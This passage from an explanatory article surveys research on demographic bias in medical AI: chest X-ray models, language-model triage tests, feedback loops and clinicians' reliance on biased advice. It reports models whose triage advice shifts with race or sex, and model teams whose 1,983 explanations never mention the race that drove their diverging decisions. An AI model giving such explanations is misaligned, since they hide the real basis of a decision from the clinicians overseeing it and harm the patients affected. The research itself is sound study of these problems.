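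Researchers often look for shortcuts in a model already trained to detect disease. Such a network converts each image into a list of numbers (1,024 in the network that Glocker's team used), and a final layer weighs them to make the prediction. Researchers replace that layer with a new one trained to predict race from the same numbers. When Glocker and colleagues did this at Stanford, the new layer identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The result was also 0.78 for a network trained only on everyday photographs, with no X-rays, and 0.67 for a network with random weights.

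Finding information about race inside a disease model proves very little, because so much of it survives almost any processing of an X-ray. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes similar traces of age, race and sex in models that read photographs of the retina and the skin. The important question is whether the final layer gives weight to those traces when it predicts disease.

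The evidence on that question is mixed. Glocker's team plotted the features of the disease model and saw no obvious alignment between race and disease, whereas younger patients clearly clustered with "no finding". In statistical tests, however, the model's scores for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients, and the researchers acknowledge that their plots could miss a weak effect. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking this more directly, by measuring whether a model's unfairness rises and falls with the amount of information it encodes about the characteristic. Even a positive result would need interpretation, because in the example of the faint shadow, a model that used age gave more accurate probabilities than one that ignored it.

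### Models that learn from reports

Newer systems called vision-language foundation models learn from pairs of images and text, so they do not need a list of labels for each image. Users can then apply them to diseases they were not specifically trained to detect. CheXzero, for instance, learned from the Boston X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. To check for pneumonia, it compares the image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and measures which matches more closely.

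Training a model without software-generated labels could in principle remove the errors those labels introduce. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five chest X-ray collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero detected pleural effusion with an AUROC of 0.94 and matched or outperformed three board-certified radiologists on the findings compared. But its rate of missed disease differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did, especially between White men and Black women.

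This comparison addresses some of the objections to the 2021 study. Radiologists had labelled the test images themselves, and the model and the three radiologists read the same images, so an unusual mix of patients would have affected all of their results. But the test set had only 666 images. If it resembled the whole Stanford collection, in which 5% of images come from Black patients, only about 36 would come from Black patients, and fewer still from Black women with any given disease.

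In the larger Boston collection, Yang and colleagues found a striking gap: CheXzero wrongly gave "no finding" to sick women aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than to sick women over 80. This result fits the earlier ones. The critics' explanation fits too, since young women are more often healthy and the groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Yang's team confirmed that prevalence differed significantly between groups in this collection, but did not report how much of the 20-point gap would remain in a balanced test.

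In the Spanish collection, the team examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. For 45 of them, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For 31, it differed by more than 5 points between women and men, and the largest difference was 24 points, for multiple nodules. Some of these figures are based on very few patients. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for a breathing tube in the neck, which appeared in only 163 images across all ages.

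Learning from reports did not reliably make CheXzero fairer. Compared with a conventional network of similar accuracy, it had smaller gaps between patient groups on the Boston test images but generally larger ones on the other four collections. One reason may be that when a radiologist overlooks an illness, it is missing from both the report and any label derived from it.

Yang's team suggests that the demographic information the model encodes could explain its bias. A new final layer could identify Black patients from CheXzero's features with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. But Glocker's team also obtained 0.78, on Stanford images, from the network trained on everyday photographs. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* provides better evidence by comparing the features of another foundation model with those of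 a conventional one. The foundation model's features separated the sexes and racial groups more, but this result doesn't show how the model uses demographic information either.

In 2026, researchers have focused more on how to measure such gaps. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) balances its test images across groups, much as Glocker's team did. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined rare findings, which give a model few examples to learn from and even fewer from each subgroup. On 78,946 Boston images, their model missed 87% of rare findings overall, 90% in the worst-served insurance group and 95% in the worst-served racial group.

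The researchers then lowered the thresholds for rare findings, without retraining the model, to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of the flags correct. The overall share of missed findings fell to 74%, and the share in the worst-served racial group fell to 88%. The share fell in every group the researchers report, but the gap between the worst-served racial group and the overall figure grew from about 8 points to 14. The number of rare findings flagged also tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays, so a hospital that made this change would need radiologists with time to check them.

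## Do language models judge identical patients differently?

The dispute over chest X-rays was hard to settle because the patient groups differed in age and illness. Researchers who test language models can avoid that problem by writing one case, changing a single detail about the patient, such as race or income, and checking whether the model's advice changes. In several of these tests, models rate a Black patient as more urgent than an otherwise identical White patient. In others, they recommend hospital for young men and an outpatient appointment for young women. Some recent tests find no difference by race or sex.

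### One case, one changed detail

In one case from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a 38-year-old has vomiting, blood in the urine, and pain in the left side that began suddenly three hours ago. The prompt tells the model to act as an emergency physician, rate the pain from 0 to 10, and choose a class of painkiller. The case has eight versions that differ only in the patient's race and sex, so the patient is a White man in one and a Black woman in another. A second set of prompts gives only a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, because developers train models to be careful about race and an explicit label might make their answers more cautious.

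Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore run each version of a prompt several times and check how often the answer changes. In earlier work that Young and Matthews cite, one clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats. If changing the patient's race also changed 8.7% of answers, that would not be evidence of bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) avoids this variation by switching off the random choice.

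That does not remove every source of noise, because a trivial change of wording can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they merely reworded a sentence in each case. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant once they allowed for the effect of rewording.

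A count of changed answers can also hide a bias, since it ignores direction. Suppose rewording changes 14 answers in 100, half towards more urgent care and half towards less. If changing the patient's race also changes 14, but all 14 changes give the Black patient a less urgent rating, the count is the same and the bias is severe. A model can also change many answers without strongly favouring either group. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, more than any other model, but rated the woman less urgent only 0.92 times as often as the man. That looks more like instability than a strong preference. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man.

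### Which of the two answers is wrong?

These tests measure how much the advice depends on the descriptor. They do not measure error, because nobody has to know the right answer to run them. American emergency departments mostly sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Suppose the right level for a patient is 3, and three invented models give these answers:

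| | White version | Black version | Gap | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 level | The Black patient |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 level | The White patient |
| Model 3 | 4 | 4 | None | Both |

The test gives the same result for the first two models, although the first overstates the Black patient's urgency and the second makes the White patient wait too long. The third model passes the test even though its predictions are wrong for every patient.

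ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, somewhat resembles the third model. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. Epocrates reported in *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) that race and gender had no significant effect.

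Measuring error requires real patients and some record of how ill they were. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* gave a language model pairs of children whose urgency clinicians had already rated. The model picked the more urgent child nearly 90% of the time when that child was an infant, but only half the time when an adolescent was more urgent than an infant. If the clinicians were right, this is a systematic error against adolescents. However, the children differed in much more than age, so the comparison cannot show that age caused the error.

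### Black patients moved up the queue

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* one of the largest tests of whether changing a patient's description changes a model's recommendations. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They recommended mental health assessments several times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for others, and advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns.

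The income result repeats a familiar inequality, but the result for Black patients is the opposite of the pattern in human triage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, found a difference in the same direction in teams of models. Developers build such teams hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first assessed a patient separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some or all of the others' decisions. A final step combined the five answers into one. The researchers tested five models with four patterns of communication, such as a chain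 or a ring, on 120 real emergency cases from Boston, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version of the cases than for the White version, and in the other three there was no gap. The gaps were small, averaging between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level for each combination, which is like moving two to seven patients in every hundred up by one level. The runs are also not fully independent, since they all reuse the same 120 cases. But noise would make each version the more urgent about equally often, and when copies of Llama answered alone, the Black version was the more urgent in 99 of the 110 pairs that differed.

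Combining five answers cannot remove an error that all five share, and discussion among the copies can even entrench the bias. In one case, a 47-year-old man with a history of cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies put him at level 3 when he was described as White. When he was described as Black, three put him at level 2 and two at level 3, and those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion.

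Wang and colleagues also claim that every model has a pattern of communication that amplifies its bias, but the evidence is thin. In one of their examples, the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047 across 360 comparisons, an increase equivalent to one triage level for one patient.

Attempts to reduce the gap had mixed results. Telling the final step to ignore race, or hiding race from it, made almost no difference, because the five answers it was combining already contained the gap. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving each copy a different version of the patient worked well when all five could read one another's answers. The simplest remedy, removing race from everything the team read, also worked well. Accuracy barely changed. In a further experiment, two of the models explained their decisions. None of the 1,983 explanations behind the diverging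 decisions mentioned race, so a doctor who read them would have seen nothing wrong.

The warning's effect would fit over-correction, with the models raising the urgency of Black patients to avoid seeming biased against them, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that the shift is harmful because it leads to unnecessary tests and admissions and takes emergency staff away from other patients. However, compared with the levels recorded at the hospital, the models set urgency too low more often than too high, and for four of the five models the average error was slightly smaller for the Black version. On these cases, then, the gap seems to come more from underestimating the urgency of White patients slightly more than from giving Black patients excessive care, although the recorded levels may themselves be biased.

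Patients with identical records can also face different risks. Studies of oximeters found that a reading of 93% hides dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients. A model that treated a Black patient with that reading as slightly more urgent would be making sound use of a real difference in risk. This cannot justify a general preference for any group, and it would not explain why a label such as LGBTQIA+ should lead to a mental health assessment for someone with an unrelated complaint.

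### A real difference in risk, badly used

The largest gap between the sexes appears in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026). The study gave language models a single set of symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model referred younger patients to an emergency room.

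| | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The difference disappeared when the patients were 65. The models had tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that has no known cause and mostly affects women of childbearing age. For the men, they still considered a tumour or other mass possible.

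The models correctly treated this condition as more common in young women, but they wrongly treated a likely diagnosis as a reason not to hurry. Suppose that 10% of young men with these symptoms have a tumour or a clot, and only 4% of young women do, because more of the women have this condition instead. If a doctor would want an urgent scan for anyone whose risk is above 1%, both patients should go to hospital. A real difference in risk justifies different advice only when the two patients fall on different sides of the threshold. This condition can also cause permanent loss of sight, and the models rated the severity of the women's symptoms about as high as the men's, at 7 to 9 out of 10.

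Repeating one case 30 times shows that the result is stable, but not how often such cases arise. *EQUITRIAGE* covers thousands of cases and finds a much smaller imbalance. Gemini-3-Flash rated the woman less urgent 1.34 times as often as it did the man, and two of the five models were close to even. Gemini's imbalance disappeared when Young and Matthews changed only the gender and kept the name the same, but DeepSeek's remained. Testing with only one kind of cue can therefore miss a bias that another kind would reveal.

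Fewer studies have examined combinations of characteristics or other countries. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together in emergency triage. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found effects of sex, ethnicity, income and insurance that varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for instance, suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

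### Labels that carry a stigma

In *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, changed the descriptor in cases where the outcome was known. They took real records from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritise. With neutral records, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated at rates well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and counted how often the model switched to the other patient.

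*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. In each of these switches, the patient who lost priority is the one who got worse, so the switch is an error, unlike a gap between two versions of an invented case.

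Stigmatizing phrases did more harm than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases do not always state the same facts. In one pair, the neutral phrase is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatizing one is "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second describes a patient in more immediate danger from an overdose or a serious infection, which makes it a worse reason to lower the patient's priority. This difference also means that the test does not isolate the effect of tone.

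The test is also one-sided. It attaches the label only to the patient who deteriorates, so a label that lowers priority can only do harm in it. Suppose that when a frequent visitor and another patient look equally ill, the frequent visitor is the one who deteriorates in 40% of pairs. A model that favoured the other patient would be right in 60% of pairs, but this test would count only its mistakes. To learn whether the label is a useful signal, a hospital would have to follow patients who really are frequent visitors. The study does show that when the signal is wrong, the patients harmed are people whom emergency staff already tend to take less seriously.

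Adding race, language or insurance status did not consistently cause harmful switches. This is compatible with the finding that teams of models favour Black patients, because moving a Black patient up the queue does no harm in this test if that patient is the one about to deteriorate.

### Results without a gap, and the models behind them

The broadest null result comes from the pain study by Young and Matthews, which tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning. None of the 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient was significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Doctors have long given Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than White patients. These results are good evidence that the models do not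 reproduce that disparity when they rate pain.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. An 11-point gap like this between patients could have gone undetected in the first part. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

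None of these studies tested the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling in December 2026. The pain study is the most current. It included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open-weight model released in October, but its models from the three American companies were small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and colleagues used open-weight models such as Llama 3.3, and the nine models in the *Nature Medicine* study date from 2025 or earlier. Old and small models still matter because hospitals increasingly run open-weight models on their own computers to protect privacy and save money.

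Newer models are not necessarily less biased. Pain research offers some evidence of improvement, since an early study found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a later one found none in GPT-4 and Gemini. (Yang and colleagues repeated the early experiment with a comparison for rewording, and rewording alone produced a corresponding difference for four of the five significant differences.) But the models that directed young women away from the emergency room are newer than most of those that showed no differences in the later pain study.

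## What happens to patients once a biased model is in use?

A wrong score harms a patient only if it affects what someone does. If a warning score is too low for a patient who is about to deteriorate, the rapid response team gets no alert, treatment may start later, and the patient may do worse. The effect of the error can shrink or grow at each step. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) cites 2023 data showing that 65% of US hospitals use prediction tools, and notes that whether a performance gap leads to unequal care depends partly on what a hospital uses the model for.

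### From a low score to a worse outcome

Suppose 1,000 patients in each of two groups are about to deteriorate. A model flags 800 of them in Group A and 600 in Group B. Staff give early treatment to 70% of flagged patients and to the 40% of missed patients whom they notice themselves. Early treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 15%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 600 |
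| Treated early | 640 | 580 |
| Deaths | 168 | 171 |

The 20-point gap in sensitivity leads to a 6-point gap in early treatment and a difference of three deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference in deaths is the product of the gap in sensitivity (0.2), the increase in a patient's chance of early treatment when the model flags them (0.7 − 0.4), and the reduction in the risk of death from early treatment (0.05). If early treatment had no effect, the biased scores would cause no extra deaths. If staff gave early treatment to everyone the model flagged and nobody else, ten more patients per 1,000 would die in Group B than in Group A.

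The effect of a biased model also depends on how well staff did without it. Suppose that without the model they notice and treat 40% of deteriorating patients early in Group A but only 20% in Group B. With the same biased model, they treat 64% early in Group A and 50% in Group B. The gap in treatment narrows from 20 points to 14, so a biased model can reduce a disparity if care was unequal enough before.

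A lower threshold would flag more patients in Group B but also produce more false alarms. Hospitals often cannot handle the extra alarms, and many review only the highest-scoring patients. A patient can then miss out on review because other patients' scores rose.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated this with the records of 78,475 emergency visits to one academic hospital. Their model predicted, three hours after arrival, whether a patient would need admission. They compared a version retrained on its old inputs with one that also used laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. Among patients without laboratory results who were later admitted, the share included in the 20% of all patients the model ranked at highest risk was 18.8% with the old inputs and 4.2% with the laboratory results added. In a typical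 test set with 889 such patients, the number included fell from 167 to 38. The list still improved overall, including 38.4% of all admitted patients instead of 35.9%.

The new version had learned to predict lower risk for untested patients, who are less ill on average. Its calibration for them improved, with their average predicted risk falling from 33.9% to 26.7%, closer to the 22.7% whom doctors admitted. Their scores were still too high on average, but they dropped off the short list because tested patients now ranked above them. The short list was only part of the reason they were missed. When the researchers instead flagged everyone above a fixed risk, the new version flagged more visits than the old one but caught only 5.8% of the untested patients who needed admission.

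Untested patients on Medicaid lost the most in relative terms, falling from 6.3% caught to 0.7%. At a second hospital it was Black patients, who fell from 14.9% to 1.6% and were also the least likely to have had tests within three hours. All of these patients reached a hospital bed without the list's help, so if a hospital did use such a list to decide whom to see first, the likeliest harm would be delay. (Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients undid most of the loss.)

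### When testing follows the recorded cases

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that a feedback loop occurs when a model's training or validation data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. The hospital with unequal testing could easily create one. It recorded eight cases from 80 tests in Group A and five from 50 tests in Group B, although each group had ten cases among its 100 patients.

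Next year the hospital again has 130 tests for two similar groups, and it uses last year's records to decide how many each group gets. The table shows two ways of doing this, with an equal split for comparison.

| How the hospital shares the tests | Tests (A, B) | Cases recorded (A, B) | Cases missed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded cases | 80, 50 | 8, 5 | 2, 5 |
| First to the group with more recorded cases | 100, 30 | 10, 3 | 0, 7 |
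| Equally | 65, 65 | 6.5, 6.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

Under the proportional rule, the hospital again splits the tests 80 and 50, and gets the same results. The gap never closes, and each year's records match the previous year's. Under the second rule, the gap widens immediately and then stays the same. With only 100 tests, Group B would get none, and its records would show no disease. The hospital finds 13 cases under all three rules, so if it counted only the total, it would have no reason to change its rule.

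This arithmetic leaves out chance. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar rule for police patrols. Each day an officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record there, and adds any new discovery to the tally. If the true crime rates are equal, each area's share of the patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting tallies and on luck. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate ends up with every patrol. Suppose a hospital allocated tests this way between two equally ill groups, starting from eight recorded cases in Group A and five in the other. Group A's long-run share of the tests would have a 95% chance of falling between 35% and 85%, and the hospital could never learn from its records that the groups were equally ill.

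Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the feedback loop, because those reports do not depend on where the police go. The medical equivalent is a patient who arrives with symptoms and gets a diagnosis whatever the model's score. With inputs of 10% and 11% and equal weight on discovered and reported crimes, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the first area 46.4% of the patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. Enough independent data can therefore keep a small difference from growing steadily larger. It would help much less if people in Group B also struggled to see a doctor, since their cases would then be underreported too.

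A hospital may also not learn how patients would have done under different care. It can see whether a patient returns after a three-day stay, but not whether two more days would have changed the outcome. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that one group gains nothing from staying past the third day. If the hospital always discharges that group on day three, retraining the model on the resulting records cannot correct the mistake, because they include no longer stays for that group.

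Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, simulated a hospital that discharges patients until the number remaining reaches a target, rather than discharging each patient at a fixed risk. Because some weeks are busier than others, similar patients stay for different lengths of time, which provides the missing data without a deliberate experiment. The simulation used the records of 17,947 patients in Indiana and started from a model that underestimated risk for Black patients. After 50 rounds of retraining, prediction error was about a quarter lower than under the best threshold rules. It fell for both Black and White patients, but the gap between them did not shrink.

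### A model that stays accurate because it does harm

A feedback loop can also begin with a model that makes no systematic error. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who benefited most from the treatment no longer receive it.

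In an invented example of what happens to the model's performance, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in those with slow-growing tumours.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The AUROC can also fall when patients do better. Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another will have a heart attack, and doctors give the second group a drug that halves its risk. With 100 patients in each group, the drug prevents 15 heart attacks but the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might stop using it.

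Calibration is a better warning sign here. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% survived. Van Amsterdam's team proves that, in the setting they study, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. However, the warning disappears once the hospital retrains on the new records, because the next version correctly predicts 20%.

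*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one therefore die without it, and the model, retrained on those deaths, predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO improves enough to save some of them, the hospital will not find out.

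A similar loop occurs in Paulus and Kent's example, where intensive care doctors use a predicted risk of death to judge whether treatment is futile. Even an accurate model could prolong the disadvantage of patients who received worse care in the past.

The effect on patients depends largely on whether a bad prognosis brings them more care or less, and a hospital can switch from one to the other without changing the model. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, gave an example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital predicts recovery after knee replacement, intending to offer intensive rehabilitation to the patients who would benefit. But places are scarce, so it reserves them for those with the best predicted recovery. The other patients get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, as the model predicted.

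These are thought experiments and proofs. The proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. Ian Simpson, another Edinburgh professor, told the Science Media Centre in 2025 that the National Health Service did not yet use such models widely.

### Do clinicians correct biased advice?

The loops are weaker if doctors overrule bad scores. In the 2019 study of the cost score, doctors choosing patients for extra care corrected little or none of the bias. Other researchers have tested this directly by giving clinicians deliberately biased advice.

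The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians, who worked in 13 states according to The Hospitalist, judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model for some cases and from a model with a built-in bias for others, such as rating pneumonia highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on.

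The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised this to 75.9% and the biased one lowered it to 61.7%, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, that should have exposed the bias. Healthcare Dive reported that this gain was not statistically significant.

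Biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as good advice raised it. If those effects carried over to a hospital, a model that was reliable for 80% of patients and biased for the other 20% would leave average accuracy almost unchanged but lower accuracy for the 20% by 11 percentage points.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether biased advice leads people to treat groups differently. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts in the study each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary presented him as Muslim. Participants without AI advice showed no significant bias.

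Other participants got recommendations from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Clinicians in this group had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for a Black man as for a White man, and 1.49 times the odds for a Muslim man as for a man whose summary didn't mention religion. If they called the police for 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for 51% of Black men. The ratios for non-experts were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training did not clearly protect against the model's bias.

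When the biased model only flagged a call for risk of violence, without recommending an action, neither gap was significant. Adam and colleagues conclude that careful wording can limit the damage. For race, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 79 clinicians saw these flags and the range of uncertainty for Black men (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 found among clinicians who received recommendations. The 79 clinicians also showed no sign of following the flags, though those who saw flags from an unbiased model did. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged calls too often to be believable.

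*From Algorithm to Bedside* uses the term automation bias for clinicians deferring to an algorithm when their own judgement would have been correct. In both experiments, the clinicians had a case in front of them and a reason to think about it. On a ward, a score that is too low may produce no alert, so clinicians have no prompt to consider the patient and no advice to overrule. The same article cites an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Staff had to find the missed patients without the model's help while responding to alerts about others.

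### Evidence on patients' health

None of these simulations and experiments, nor the study of the cost score, followed real patients to see whether a model changed the gap in health between groups.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers 9,938 patients at one academic centre in 2021 and 2022. It links the introduction of an AI warning system to a 10.4-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. Calls and transfers depend partly on staff decisions, so the result is not purely a measure of health.

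Overall results like this one, or the fall in deaths in New Jersey, cannot show whether a disparity grew or shrank. If 80% of patients gained 13 points and the other 20% gained nothing, the average gain would still be 10.4. Nobody would be worse off, but if that 20% had already been at higher risk, the gap between the groups would have widened by 13 points.

In the study of more than five million emergency visits that found a gap between Black men and White women, staff assigned priority using the Emergency Severity Index, without a trained model. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, reports that staff gave 3.3% of all patients too low a priority, and did so about 19% more often for Black patients than for White patients. The study compared each patient's priority with the care the visit turned out to require. This is good evidence that errors were unequal in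 practice, but it does not establish how many patients became sicker while they waited.

Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams favour trials that randomly give a model to some clinicians or hospital units and not to others. To learn about disparities, researchers would have to compare the gap between patient groups in one arm with the same gap in the other. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

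Studies would also have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths. In the invented example, the biased scores led to three extra deaths per 1,000 deteriorating patients in Group B. Even if the groups were otherwise identical, a study would need about 250,000 deteriorating patients in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting the 6-point gap in early treatment would take only about 1,000 patients in each group. A hospital is therefore much more likely to catch a biased model by recording who gets treated, and how soon, than by waiting for a difference in deaths.

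## Which differences would remain in the best possible model?

A hospital that finds a gap in prediction error between patient groups could retrain the model, collect more records or add a new test, each of which corrects a different fault. Part of the gap may remain even in the best possible model built on the same inputs, because those inputs don't contain enough information to show who will become ill.

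To tell these possibilities apart, researchers compare a model with the best possible (Bayes-optimal) model, which returns the true probability of the outcome given the available inputs. If 30% of patients with the same test results will deteriorate, this model gives each of them a score of 30%. Its scores will still differ from individual outcomes, because each patient either deteriorates or does not.

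### Noise, model bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's average error in a group into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model makes. Model bias is the distance between the best possible prediction and the prediction that a training method gives on average, over many different samples of patients. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. (Model bias concerns only how well a model fits its labels, so a model that reproduces a biased label perfectly has none.) The gap between two groups is then

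error_A − error_B = (noise_A − noise_B) + (model bias_A − model bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B).

The sum is simplest for squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorates, 0 otherwise). In an invented example, all patients within a group have the same inputs.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
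| True risk given the inputs | 10% | 30% | |
| Average prediction over many training samples | 10% | 20% | |
| Standard deviation of the predictions | 5 points | 10 points | |
| Noise | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.1200 |
| Model bias | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| Total squared error | 0.0925 | 0.2300 | 0.1375 |

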